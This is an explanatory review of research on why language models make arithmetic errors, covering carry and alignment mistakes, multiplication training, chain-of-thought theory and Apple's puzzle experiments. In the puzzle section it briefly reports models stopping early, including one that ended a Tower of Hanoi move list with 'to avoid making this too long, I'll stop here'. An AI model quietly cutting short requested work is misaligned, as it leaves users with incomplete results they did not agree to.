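Bie and colleagues generated 100 random sums at each length from 1 to 100 digits, 10,000 in all, and asked each model for only the answer. They tested six models, plus a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. They scored the replies generously, ignoring commas and counting a reply with several numbers as correct if any of them was right. Other wordings of the question didn't significantly improve the results.

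Most of the models made a noticeable number of mistakes even at 20 digits. Accuracy fell further as the numbers grew, but not smoothly. Some models did better at certain lengths than at slightly shorter ones, which suggests that something besides the number of steps affects accuracy.

Two kinds of mistake account for most of the errors. The first is misalignment, where the model adds the numbers as if one of them were shifted left or right by some number of digits. For example, 555,555 + 123,456 is 679,011, but shifting the first number one place to the left gives 5,555,550 + 123,456 = 5,679,006. Bie and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if its first six digits matched those of a sum with a shift of up to ten places. A random answer would match about 0.002% of the time.

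The second kind is the close-carry error, which happens when a column's total is just below or at the threshold for carrying. If the model carries from a column that comes to 9, the next digit to the left is one too high, and if it doesn't carry from a column that comes to 10, that digit is one too low. In the two sums at the start of this section, starting the answer to 4,567 + 2,433 with a 6 is a close-carry error because the hundreds column comes to 10, and starting the answer to 4,567 + 2,432 with a 7 is one because the hundreds column comes to 9.

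| Model | Digits per token | Errors that are misalignments or close carries (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 92.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | up to 3 | 87.9 |
| GPT-4o | up to 3 | 77.5 |
| GPT-5 | up to 3 | 62.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 | 60.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1 | 55.6 |

Claude Opus 4.1 mostly made close-carry errors, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly misaligned the numbers. A close-carry error usually leaves the answer nearly right, but a misalignment can make almost every digit wrong. Some of the remaining errors were runaway answers, at least 1.5 times as long as the correct one and sometimes thousands of digits long.

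### How tokens affect alignment

GPT-5 did noticeably better when the number of digits in each number was a multiple of three, especially with longer numbers. In those cases, every token holds exactly three digits. Otherwise, each number ends in a token of one or two digits, and GPT-5 seems more likely to make mistakes with such a token present.

Other evidence also suggests that models misalign numbers by pairing up the wrong tokens, not the wrong digits. Misalignment errors rose and fell with a period of three in GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, which all use three-digit tokens, but not in the models that use single-digit tokens. The most common misalignment was three places in GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 and one place in the Gemini and Gemma models, which is one token in each case.

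The models that read single digits made more misalignment errors overall, so we can't conclude that three-digit tokens are bad for addition. A 60-digit number is only 20 three-digit tokens, and having fewer tokens to line up may well help. The trouble seems to come from mixing tokens of different lengths. But Bie and colleagues can't be sure of the cause, because they compared existing models that differ in many other ways instead of retraining one model with different tokens.

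### Close carries as independent risks

About a fifth of the columns in a random long sum are close carries. Bie and colleagues tried a simple description in which the model gets every other column right and makes a mistake at each close carry with the same probability p, independently of the others. The chance of a correct answer is then (1 − p)ⁿ for n close carries, the same formula as for any chain of independent steps.

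They tested this on sums with exactly 15 close carries, which are typically about 75 digits long. For each model they chose the p that matched its overall error rate, then checked whether the formula also predicted where the first mistake would fall. The predictions were close for Gemma 3 27B and less accurate for some of the other models, several of which were unusually reliable at the last close carry. If p were 1%, a model would get 86% of these sums right.

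An error rate that stays the same from one close carry to the next suggests that models apply some general but unreliable procedure. A model that had never learned to carry would fail far more often, and one that had properly learned the school method wouldn't find a column that sums to 10 harder than one that sums to 14.

### Why running code didn't remove every error

Gemini 2.5 Pro was much more accurate when it could run code, because it usually wrote a short Python script to do the sum, and a script can't misalign the numbers or miss a carry. The remaining errors happened when the model answered without running code or miscopied the script's correct result.

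A user who needs an exact result should therefore read the program's own output, not the model's repetition of it.

### A carry with noise in it

*The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model estimates the carry as a continuous quantity, with some random error, and then rounds down. This may be why close carries are hard.

They call this quantity the carry potential. To find it for a given column, add up the digits in each column to its right, ignoring carries, then divide the nearest column's total by 10, the next by 100 and so on, and add the results. For the first digit of 4,567 + 2,433, the columns to the right total 9, 9 and 10, so the carry potential is

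9/10 + 9/100 + 10/1000 = 1.000.

Rounding down gives a carry of 1. For 4,567 + 2,432, the totals are 9, 9 and 9, the potential is 0.999, and rounding down gives 0. A model whose estimate of the potential is even slightly off would often get one of the two carries wrong.

Wen and colleagues assume that the error follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They fitted σ to the mistakes of Qwen3-4B on 10,000 sums, each adding three ten-digit numbers, and got about 0.05. With that value, the chance of a wrong carry depends heavily on how close the potential is to a whole number:

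| Carry potential | Chance of a wrong carry (%) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | practically 0 |
| 0.90 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 16 |
| 0.999 | 49 |

These figures only illustrate the formula for sums of two numbers, because Wen and colleagues tested sums of three or more. Lower noise would barely help with the last row. Even if σ were 0.01, a model would still get the carry wrong 46% of the time at a potential of 0.999.

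As the formula predicts, the actual error rates peaked near whole numbers and fell almost to zero halfway between them. The formula accounted for about 80% of the variation in Qwen3-4B's error rate, and for about 70% in both Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 4B. Noise grew quickly with the number of addends, from 0.05 for three numbers to 0.12 for four and 0.25 for five. At 0.25, the chance of an error is about 5% even when the carry potential is halfway between two whole numbers, where errors are least likely.

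This account fits well with the results of Bie and colleagues. For a sum of two numbers, their close carries are exactly the cases where the potential is at least 0.9 and less than 1.1. Within that range, Bie and colleagues give every close carry the same risk, while Wen and colleagues give the closest ones a much higher risk. Both accounts can fit the same data because the digits further to the right are random, so the risks average out. Testing sums with particular digits, such as long runs of nines, would easily tell the accounts apart. The pattern also seems to be specific to addition, since Bolton and colleagues didn't find it in multiplication.

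### Do models really represent the carry this way?

A formula can predict errors well without describing what happens inside the network, so Wen and colleagues also looked for the carry in Qwen3-4B's internal states. They trained small classifiers to read the current column's total and the carry potential from those states. When the digit the model was about to write didn't match these two readings, they replaced it with the digit that did.

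This raised accuracy per digit modestly, from 86.3% to 89.6%. In a variation that used the classifiers for both quantities and allowed no margin for error, the method got 86.7% of digits right. With the true column total in place of the classifier's reading, it got 90.5%, and with the true carry it got 96.0%. So the model's internal states hold the column total quite reliably, but the carry less so.

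They also pushed the final layer's internal state from "4, with a carry of 1" towards "5, with a carry of 2", which changed the model's answer from 4 to 5. States close to a whole-number boundary needed a smaller push, as their account predicts. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the final layer is where the model chooses its next digit. Pushing it towards 5 might change the answer without affecting any real carry.

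Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, set a stricter test. An intervention succeeded only if changing the carry into one column changed that column's digit correctly and left the rest of the answer alone. Dalton used the open model Olmo 3 7B and sums of up to six digits. A classifier could read the carries from the model's internal states, but none of three methods for changing them worked reliably. Copying in the state from a sum with the opposite carry never produced the predicted answer in 64 attempts. A more elaborate method that learns which part of the state to swap succeeded 12.5% of the time at best.

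Olmo 3 may still have an internal carry despite these failures. The carry could be spread over many places, or Dalton could have intervened in the wrong one. For small numbers, researchers have changed the stored number and watched the answer change to match. For carries in long sums, they can predict the errors and read the carry, but nobody seems to have shown that the model uses the carry they read.

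### Whether the weakness is permanent

Networks of this kind can add perfectly. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, trained a small transformer only on addition and verified its method in full, including the rare cases. Wen and colleagues examined models of this type at two stages of training. A partly trained one had the same peaks of error near whole numbers as the general-purpose models, while a fully trained one had much more clearly separated internal states for different digits. More training on addition may therefore fix noisy carries. General models' training data contains relatively little long addition, and one slightly wrong digit probably adds very little to their training loss.

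Extra training isn't always enough, however. *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026) describes an AI agent that made two small Qwen2.5 models add exactly by writing new neurons and attention heads into them. The modified models got all 100 test sums right at every length from 1 to 30 digits, although the agent had been able to run them only on numbers of up to 12 digits. The original 1.5-billion-parameter model became less accurate as the numbers grew, and so did a version that received ordinary training on the agent's practice material. The result shows that a transformer needs only a modest number of extra weights to add reliably without writing out steps. It doesn't prove that the original network had room for an exact method, since the agent added new parts.

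These November 2026 experiments, like those of Wen and colleagues, used models released before mid-2026. They show that the weakness persists in small open models that answer directly. Nobody appears to have repeated the 100-length test on the leading models released since, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. These models probably do much better than the ones Bie and colleagues tested, if only because they can reason at length before answering or run code. A high score would therefore be weak evidence that they can add in a single pass.

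## Why multiplication is harder than addition

To fill in one column of a sum, a solver adds two digits and a carry of 0 or 1. A column of a product can require multiplying many pairs of digits and adding the results, and its carry can be much larger.

Number the digits of each factor from the right, starting at 0. In 123 × 456, the first factor has a₀ = 3, a₁ = 2 and a₂ = 1, and the second has b₀ = 6, b₁ = 5 and b₂ = 4. Column k of the answer begins with a column sum, which adds up every product of two digits whose positions total k:

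sₖ = the sum of aᵢ × bⱼ over all i + j = k.

The solver adds the incoming carry and writes down the last digit of the total, which is (sₖ + carry) mod 10, the remainder after dividing by ten. The rest of the total, divided by ten, becomes the carry into the next column. For 123 × 456 this gives:

| Column | Digit products | Column sum | Incoming carry | Total | Digit written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
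| Units | 3×6 | 18 | 0 | 18 | 8 |
| Tens | 3×5 + 2×6 | 27 | 1 | 28 | 8 |
| Hundreds | 3×4 + 2×5 + 1×6 | 28 | 2 | 30 | 0 |
| Thousands | 2×4 + 1×5 | 13 | 3 | 16 | 6 |
| Ten-thousands | 1×4 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

123 × 456 = 56,088. The hundreds column is the only one whose sum uses all six digits of the factors, while the units column uses just two. The leading digit can also depend on all six, because carries can reach it, but a rough estimate usually settles it. Here 120 × 450 = 54,000 already gives the 5. A rough estimate won't give the hundreds digit, and neither will the last digits of the factors. For example, changing 456 to 466 leaves both last digits the same but changes the hundreds digit from 0 to 3.

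The work also grows much faster with the number of digits than it does in addition. Adding two twenty-digit numbers takes twenty column sums, but multiplying them takes 20 × 20 = 400 digit products, which the solver then has to add up. The carries are larger too, reaching 35 in 9,999 × 9,999.

### A network that learns to multiply and one that doesn't

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained two copies of a very small transformer, with two layers and four attention heads, to multiply four-digit numbers. The copy with ordinary training on questions and answers got under 1% of new products right, while the other got 100%.

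The successful copy started its training with written steps. For 12 × 34, the steps would be 48 + 360 (408), where 48 is 12 × 4, 360 is 12 × 30, and 408 is the running total. After each pass through the training data, the researchers deleted eight more tokens from the start of the steps, until the model had to go straight from question to answer. They took this method from *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024). An earlier method with the same aim, in *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023), had raised GPT-2 Medium's accuracy on five-digit products from 2% to 96%.

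Two layers are therefore enough to multiply four-digit numbers without writing out intermediate steps, and the first copy failed because of how it learned. The failure wasn't caused by having to look ahead for carries either, because Bai and colleagues wrote all the numbers with the units digit first, which let the model work through the columns in the order taught at school.

The successful model works in two stages. In the first layer, each attention head looks at one digit from each factor and stores information about their product at the current token. In the second layer, just before the model writes an answer digit, other heads collect the stored products needed for that column. For the hundreds digit, these are a₂b₀, a₁b₁ and a₀b₂. The model stores the first at the token for b₀ and the other two at the token for b₂, then reads from both places. It also collects the products from the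 lower columns to compute the carry. University of Chicago's *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* compares this to a well-organized filing system.

The evidence for stored products comes mainly from which digits each head attends to, but two other tests support it. Bai and colleagues changed one digit of a factor at a time and measured how much each answer digit's score moved. In the unsuccessful model, some digits that should have affected the middle of the answer had little effect on it. They could also read each column's total, including its carry, much more accurately from the successful model's internal states than from the unsuccessful model's.

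### Why ordinary training stalls

The unsuccessful model learned the units, tens and leading digits almost at once, and the hundreds digit later. It never learned the other four. By the end it got about 81% of digits right, but almost none of its answers were completely correct, because nearly every one had a mistake in the middle. If the mistakes had been spread evenly and independently, about 19% of its answers would have been completely correct (0.81⁸). A model with 12 layers and eight heads did no better.

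Bai and colleagues describe this as a local optimum, a state that no small change to the network improves. They don't fully explain why small changes fail to help, but the digit rule suggests a reason. Training rewards the model for predicting the right digit, and computing one more product in a middle column hardly improves the prediction until the model has the others too. In the hundreds column of 123 × 456, a model that has the 12, the 10 and the carry but lacks the 6 gets 24 instead of 30, and writes 4 instead of 0. Written steps avoid this problem because each partial product has its own tokens, so the model can learn it separately.

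Bai and colleagues also found a solution that needed no written steps. During training, they attached a simple predictor to each of two heads in the second layer and used a squared-error penalty to train it to output the column's running total, sₖ plus the carry. The two-layer model then reached 99%. The penalty shrinks as the prediction gets closer, so including a missing product helps even before the digit is right, which fits the explanation above. However, the method only works if the trainer already knows which intermediate quantity the model needs, and they acknowledge that it is specific to multiplication.

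The paper's claim that a bigger model doesn't help holds only for the sizes it tested. It cites earlier work in which ordinary fine-tuning took a two-billion-parameter model to 95% accuracy. The paper treats this as a plateau, but 95% is far above 1%.

### Whether the difficulty comes from the layout

Changing only the text can also make ordinary training work. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, trained a six-layer transformer to give four-digit products directly. It got 1% right when the digits ran together, and 89%, 80% and 78% in three runs with a space between the digits. The model again learned the outer digits first and the middle ones last.

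The reason may be that the space gives the model a free position to work out the next digit. Without it, the same position has to represent the digit just written and predict the next one. Satariyan and colleagues haven't yet tested this against other explanations, such as the spaces giving the network more places to compute. They also ran the version without spaces only once.

Their model seems to use a real carry, which nobody appears to have shown for long sums in general-purpose models. They took pairs of problems whose thousands columns nearly always had the same sum but different incoming carries, and copied the model's internal state at the space before the thousands digit from one problem to the other. In up to 84% of cases, the model then wrote the digit implied by the other problem's carry. The copied state might hold the column's total rather than the carry, and the swap worked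 only partly for some other columns.

Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, takes the argument about layout much further. Wei argues that the digits are far apart only because the problem is written as a line of text, and that on a suitable two-dimensional grid every step involves only neighboring cells. Bai and colleagues instead attribute the difficulty to the model's failure to link distant digits.

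The grid multiplies binary numbers. Each row stands for one bit of the first number, each column for one bit of the second, and each cell starts with the product of its two bits. At every step, the values outside the first column move diagonally, one column closer to it. Each cell in the first column keeps the remainder after dividing by 2 and passes the rest to the next cell as a carry. For example, when the grid multiplies 5 × 7 (101 × 111 in binary), the first column receives totals of 1, 1, 2, 1 and 1, starting from the lowest place. Carrying turns these into 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 1, which is 1 + 2 + 32 = 35.

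Wei trained a 321-parameter network to apply this rule to numbers of two to six bits. The network then got every test product right at lengths up to 4,096 bits (more than 1,200 decimal digits), although the tests above 16 bits used only 50 pairs per length. Neither Bai and colleagues nor Satariyan and colleagues tested a model over a similar range.

This is impressive, but the layout isn't the only thing helping the network:

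- The grid contains every digit product before the network starts, so the network only has to line them up and add them.
- The training examples showed the correct next state of the grid, which gives the network the same sort of help as written steps.
- The network applied its rule 4,106 times to multiply 4,096-bit numbers, while a transformer answering directly has a fixed number of layers per token.

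The layout also wasn't enough for other kinds of network. A small transformer given the same grid learned to predict single steps perfectly, but failed when it had to repeat them on grids larger than those it was trained on. Wei accepts this and argues that layout and architecture have to suit each other. The leading digits of a product still depend on digits at the far end of both factors. Wei doesn't count this as a long-range dependency because the information moves across the grid one cell at a time, so that part of the disagreement is mostly about definitions.

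The two studies are easier to reconcile than Wei suggests. Both networks succeeded after getting help with intermediate results, and Bai and colleagues' model did so with the problem written as a line. Their work is good evidence that a transformer can multiply numbers of one fixed length in a direct answer, and that question-and-answer training may not teach it to. Wei's work is good evidence that a simple rule can handle numbers of any length if the network can apply it as many times as needed. It is weaker evidence about decimal multiplication, where the digit products and carries are larger.

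*Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) filled some of that gap with a pretrained language model and decimal numbers. The system lays out a problem on a grid and shows Qwen3.5-0.8B a picture of three cells at a time. The model outputs a digit, a carry and the next operation, and an ordinary program writes the results and moves to the next cells. Multiplying 74,829 by 6,153 takes 56 steps. Only 2,446 different views can occur across all the system's procedures, so Mohsenvand checked every one. A proof in Lean guarantees that a model that is right on all of them is right on numbers of any length, provided that the surrounding program is correct. Without this system, the same model solved 8 of 20 four-digit products and none with six digits.

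### How quickly accuracy falls

Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, measured how well commercial and open models multiply, using 10,000 problems that they presented as text, as images and, where possible, as audio. They summarise the size of a problem by its arithmetic load:

load = total number of digits × number of non-zero digits,

counting the digits of both factors. In 47 × 36 there are four digits and none is zero, so the load is 4 × 4 = 16. In 47 × 60 it is 4 × 3 = 12, which reflects the fact that multiplying by zero takes no work. Two five-digit numbers without zeros have a load of 100.

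The load is only a rough guide to the number of steps. The number of non-zero digit products is at most a quarter of the load, and exactly a quarter for 47 × 36 (4×3, 4×6, 7×3 and 7×6). But multiplying a two-digit number by a six-digit one has the same load as multiplying two four-digit numbers, 64, with 12 digit products instead of 16. The load also ignores carries. It still explained about half or more of the variation in correctness for most models, nearly as much as measures that count the intermediate steps.

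Accuracy fell steeply as load increased and was often near zero at loads above 100. Balter and colleagues fitted a curve for each model, and the table shows the accuracy those curves predict for typed numerals.

| Model | Load at which accuracy is 50% | Two four-digit numbers, load 64 (%) | Two five-digit numbers, load 100 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 51 | 18 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53 | 21 | 0.3 |
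| GPT-4o | 53 | 18 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 69 | 68 | 0.6 |
| Grok 4.20 | 70 | 67 | 3 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 74 | 72 | 8 |

All six models score 98% or higher on the curves at a load of 16. Adding one digit to each factor takes GPT-5.4 from getting most products right to getting almost none right.

In separate checks, the models read the numbers correctly more than 99% of the time in every format, even when they couldn't multiply them, so misreading doesn't explain these failures. The format still mattered somewhat. Grok 4.20's 50% point fell from a load of 70 to 51 when it had to read number words from an image. A model that reads a diagram perfectly may therefore still calculate worse from it than from text.

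Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception. It made no mistakes up to a load of 100 and began to make them only at around 360, on problems such as 1,632,178,320 × 5,683,473,970. It also wrote at least ten times as many tokens as the other models, so it was probably working through the steps.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Patil, Kumar and colleagues (2026) told seven older models to work step by step and tested them on factors of 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 15 digits. The smaller models' accuracy collapsed at four digits. GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 100% up to eight digits, and all seven models scored zero at 15. But the test accepted any answer within 0.5% of the correct one, so a product of two eight-digit numbers could have most of its digits wrong and still pass. This tolerance probably explains much of the contrast with GPT-4o, which could hardly multiply five-digit numbers in the stricter test.

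The newest models do far better when they can reason first. Mohsenvand gave ten language models 20 products at each of six lengths, from 2 to 20 digits, and 20 sums at each of five lengths, from 10 to 1,000 digits. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, at high reasoning settings, each got all 120 products right. Their only mistakes were on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. Adding two 1,000-digit numbers takes 1,000 column additions, while multiplying two 20-digit numbers takes 400 single-digit multiplications, so for these models the number of steps may matter more than the operation.

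Multiplication was still clearly harder for the weaker models in the same test. Mistral-Large-4, GLM-5.3 and gpt-oss-120b each solved at least 19 of the 20 thirty-digit sums, but only 7, 2 and 3 of the twenty-digit products. All of these failures came from running out of the 32,768 tokens that Mohsenvand allowed, so a higher limit might have raised the scores. In *LLM Mental Math*, an informal test by sanand0 (2025) updated in June 2026, three newer models got every product right, with factors of up to nine digits. No model had solved the nine-digit problem in May 2025, but the models' answers were checked against a wrongly rounded product, so the improvement is uncertain.

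### What wrong products look like

When a model gets a product wrong, its answer is usually close to the right size. Qwen3.5-2B's wrong products were off by 1.1% on average in Bolton and colleagues' tests. Spatial questions can involve such errors because comparing two distances takes multiplication. In the floor plan with the lamp at (1,2), the table at (4,6) and the sofa at (9,2), the squared distance from the table is 3² + 4² = 25 for the lamp and 5² + 4² = 41 for the sofa. A 1% error in either wouldn't change which is nearer, but it could easily do so if the two distances were almost equal. It would also make any answer that had to be exact wrong.

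Bolton and colleagues also found that when Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit had the same parity as the correct one (both odd or both even) 92.7% of the time. Randomly chosen wrong digits would match about 44% of the time, because four of the nine possible wrong digits have the right parity. A typical mistake would turn 47 × 36 = 1,692 into 1,672, which keeps the tens digit odd and is about 1% off. This is probably because the model stores whether a digit is odd or even separately from its exact value, as the wave-like number representations behind addition would allow.

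The pattern was weaker in two other Qwen models, at 68% to 70%, and absent in Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 4 E2B. Llama and Gemma got under 30% of all the products right, so their near-random answers may have hidden any pattern. More accurate models don't always preserve parity more often. Qwen3.5-0.8B got more products right than a larger Qwen model, 60.8% against 56.4%, but preserved parity less often.

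The errors were different in the highest columns of the longest products, where 64% to 85% of wrong digits were off by exactly one, which suggests a slightly wrong carry. The remaining mistakes in Satariyan and colleagues' small model were also nearly always off by one, and were concentrated in the middle digits. But the formula that predicts carry errors in long sums fitted Qwen3.5-2B's products worse than a flat line. Carries vary much more in products than in sums, and each column combines errors from several digit products, so it is harder to trace a mistake to any one of them.

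Some mistakes in multiplication are mistakes in addition. In *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026), a tiny model broke 983 × 43 into six partial products and got all six right: 36,000, 2,700, 3,200, 240, 120 and 9. It then had to add them in one step, and wrote 43,992 instead of 42,269. This fits evidence that the noise in a model's carries grows quickly as it adds more numbers at once.

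## Where written step-by-step reasoning breaks down

A model that writes out its steps solves many easy problems instead of one hard one, but it still has to get nearly all of them right. The tiny model that multiplied 983 by 43 calculated six partial products correctly, then made a mistake in the final addition.

Theorists have shown fairly precisely what written steps make possible. Experiments since 2025 have found that reasoning models still fail on long procedures, including ones they can describe correctly, and researchers disagree about why.

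### What written steps add

Suppose someone lines up five cups and repeatedly swaps pairs of them. Each swap acts on the order that the previous one left. A model that answers directly has to find the final order with a fixed number of layers. It can combine some swaps in parallel, but it will probably fail if there are enough swaps. A model that writes down the new order after each swap only has to apply one swap at a time.

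Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved a general version of this in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. Without written steps, the number of layers limits how many operations a transformer can do one after another. Writing T intermediate tokens raises that limit to T, and lets a transformer with a fixed number of layers solve any problem that a circuit of T logic gates can solve. They also trained small transformers on tasks such as combining shuffles and evaluating circuits. A few layers were enough when the networks wrote out steps, but without them the networks needed a very large number of layers or failed altogether.

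Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how the benefit depends on the number of steps. For a problem of n tokens:

- If the number of steps grows only as fast as log n, the model gains little. It still can't solve anything outside L, the class of problems solvable with very little memory.
- If the number grows in proportion to n, the model can imitate any finite-state machine, a device that reads its input once and remembers only which of a fixed list of states it is in. The cup game is an example, because five cups have only 120 possible orders.
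- If the number can grow as any fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, the model can solve exactly the problems in P, the class solvable in a reasonable amount of time.

The overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains that a transformer with no limit on its written steps can imitate any computer program by using its own text as memory. A model that writes enough could therefore solve large Horn SAT puzzles, which it probably couldn't solve by answering directly.

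These theorems show that suitable weights exist in somewhat idealized networks, but not that training finds them or that a real network applies each step without error.

Writing also removes noise. *A model of errors in transformers* points out that a model has to settle on one token at each step. If its internal state is slightly off the value for 7, it still writes "7", and the error disappears. But if the error is big enough for the model to write "8", later passes read that 8 as they would a correct digit.

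### Mistakes that stay in the text

Researchers test how models respond to a wrong value by planting one in their reasoning and letting them continue. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), this made every model noticeably less accurate except DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. All the models still corrected some mistakes, and on competition mathematics two strong ordinary models recovered about as often as QwQ, another reasoning model.

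Ordinary models can often fix a mistake but don't. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) measured how often models reached the right answer despite an error in their own text. DeepSeek-V3 did so 56.7% of the time. Adding the word "Wait" after the error raised this to 90.2%, almost the same as the 90.8% of DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning counterpart. The same addition raised Qwen3-32B, with its thinking switched off, from 4.5% to 79.3%. This suggests that training a model to reason largely teaches it to stop and check.

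Models can fail to correct an error even when they know where it is. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026), four open models, including Llama 3.1 8B, solved fewer than 40% of problems even when the researchers showed them where the error was. These models are fairly small, so the result may reflect their mathematical ability more than self-correction in general.

Language models sometimes recover from an error in their reasoning without writing the correction. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested R1 models on grade-school problems with an error planted in the reasoning. In 55% to 78% of the problems, the models left the error in place but still gave the right final answer. They corrected it openly less than 6% of the time. The paper's tests suggest that the models had neither memorized the answers nor ignored the reasoning and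 started again.

These recovery rates are far above the near-zero chance that Dziri and colleagues assumed in 2023, but they come from short problems. Over long tasks, mistakes can also make later mistakes more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models the plan and all the facts they needed, so that only the execution remained. Models were more likely to go wrong when the conversation contained their earlier errors. Larger models had the same problem, but models that could think before each answer were less affected.

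### Losing track, and choosing badly at the start

A chain of reasoning can also fail when every calculation in it is right, because the model has lost track of the situation or its instructions. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, using more than 3,100 runs of GPT-5 and Claude 4 models acting as agents that worked with websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They lengthened the tasks by inserting necessary steps or joining tasks together.

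As tasks got longer, planning errors and memory errors, such as forgetting a condition in the original request, became the main types of failure. A language model classified the failures, and its labels agreed closely with human labels on a sample of 40 runs. The number of steps agents could handle before failing varied greatly between settings. A simulated robot might reliably move one block but fail completely at a three-step task, while a web agent could manage about as many steps without trouble.

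Written reasoning can also fail when there are several routes to choose from, because the next step that looks best may not lead to the answer. For example, a question might ask for the country where a singer's record company is based. The singer's nationality looks promising because it is a country, but the correct route goes through the record company.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, tested Llama 3.1 8B on questions of this sort, in which the model moves through a network of linked facts. They compared three ways of choosing a link:

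- Taking the link that scored best at each step made accuracy fall quickly as the route got longer.
- Keeping several of the best-scoring routes open helped only a little.
- Following each link a few steps ahead before choosing held accuracy up much better.

The first step mattered most. When the researchers forced a correct first step, all three methods did equally well, and when they forced a tempting wrong one, all three failed. When the first step wasn't forced, the two methods that didn't look ahead usually went wrong within the first few steps and rarely recovered.

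Wang and Wu's group conclude that reasoning is different from planning. They also prove that choosing each step without looking ahead can be arbitrarily bad, and that looking one step ahead is enough in some of the cases where this fails. But "reasoning" in their proof means always taking the step that looks best now. A reasoning model that writes out two routes and compares them is looking ahead, so the proof doesn't apply to it. The experiment is better evidence about small models that don't do such a search.

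### Apple's puzzle experiments

The best-known study of these failures came from Apple in June 2025. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles whose size they could increase one step at a time:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of N disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves, so 31 for five disks and 255 for eight.
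- In Checker Jumping, N red and N blue checkers swap sides along a line with one empty space, which takes (N + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, N actors and their N agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given order.

"The Illusion of Thinking" tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models on puzzles, with and without reasoning, along with OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini. The Claude and DeepSeek models could each write up to 64,000 tokens and made 25 attempts at each puzzle size. A simulator checked every move.

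Step-by-step reasoning didn't help on the smallest puzzles, and sometimes hurt. It helped on medium ones, but every model scored zero on large ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude with reasoning was nearly perfect with five disks, and the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of puzzles with eight disks and none with nine.

Some models also seemed to stop too early. They used more thinking tokens as the puzzles got larger, but fewer near the point of collapse, even though they were still well below their token limits. The drop was sharpest in o3-mini.

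The most surprising result is that accuracy collapsed at about the same puzzle size even when Shojaee and colleagues put the solution method in the prompt. They take this as evidence that models have trouble carrying out logical steps, not only finding them. This seems right for the Tower of Hanoi, whose method is so well known that the models probably had it already and only needed to carry it out. Checker Jumping gave the same result, but it is a weaker test. The method supplied there was a general search that tries moves and backs out of dead ends, which still leaves most of the work to the model.

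### The replies and the re-tests

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that Claude Opus largely wrote, made three main objections.

The clearest problem is that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. With three seats in the boat, nobody can get six or more pairs across, so a model scored zero whatever it answered. Shojaee and colleagues removed these puzzles from the revised paper. They point out that models mostly failed even with three pairs, which takes 11 crossings.

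Lawsen also argued that models chose to stop because the answers were so long. One model broke off a list of Hanoi moves with the words "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". At roughly ten tokens a move, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks, and Lawsen concedes that most models failed well before that. Stopping early also does not explain illegal moves, and with eight disks the first one typically came about 40 moves into a 255-move solution. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the Hanoi test with a budget of 30,000 tokens, and no answer reached the limit. Output limits therefore explain little of the Hanoi result, although they may explain some of the fall in thinking tokens.

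The last objection was that listing moves tests the wrong thing. Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and in a small number of trials they nearly always wrote a correct one.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, re-tested two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, running each size ten times. The model did well on solvable River Crossing puzzles, even with 100 pairs and four seats. The 100-pair puzzle is long but repetitive, because one pair can ferry the others over, one pair per trip. Five pairs with three seats was much harder, because very few sequences work. The length of a solution is therefore a poor guide to a puzzle's difficulty.

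In one Tower of Hanoi experiment, researchers asked a model for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the current position. The model still failed consistently at around eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse and began to struggle at four disks. They mostly made legal moves, but went back and forth without finishing.

### Does each step carry the same risk?

The simplest explanation for all these collapses doesn't fit the evidence well. It assumes that errors are independent and that every step has the same risk p of error, so the chance of getting all n steps right is (1 − p)ⁿ. Under this formula, accuracy collapses as n grows, even without any failure of reasoning.

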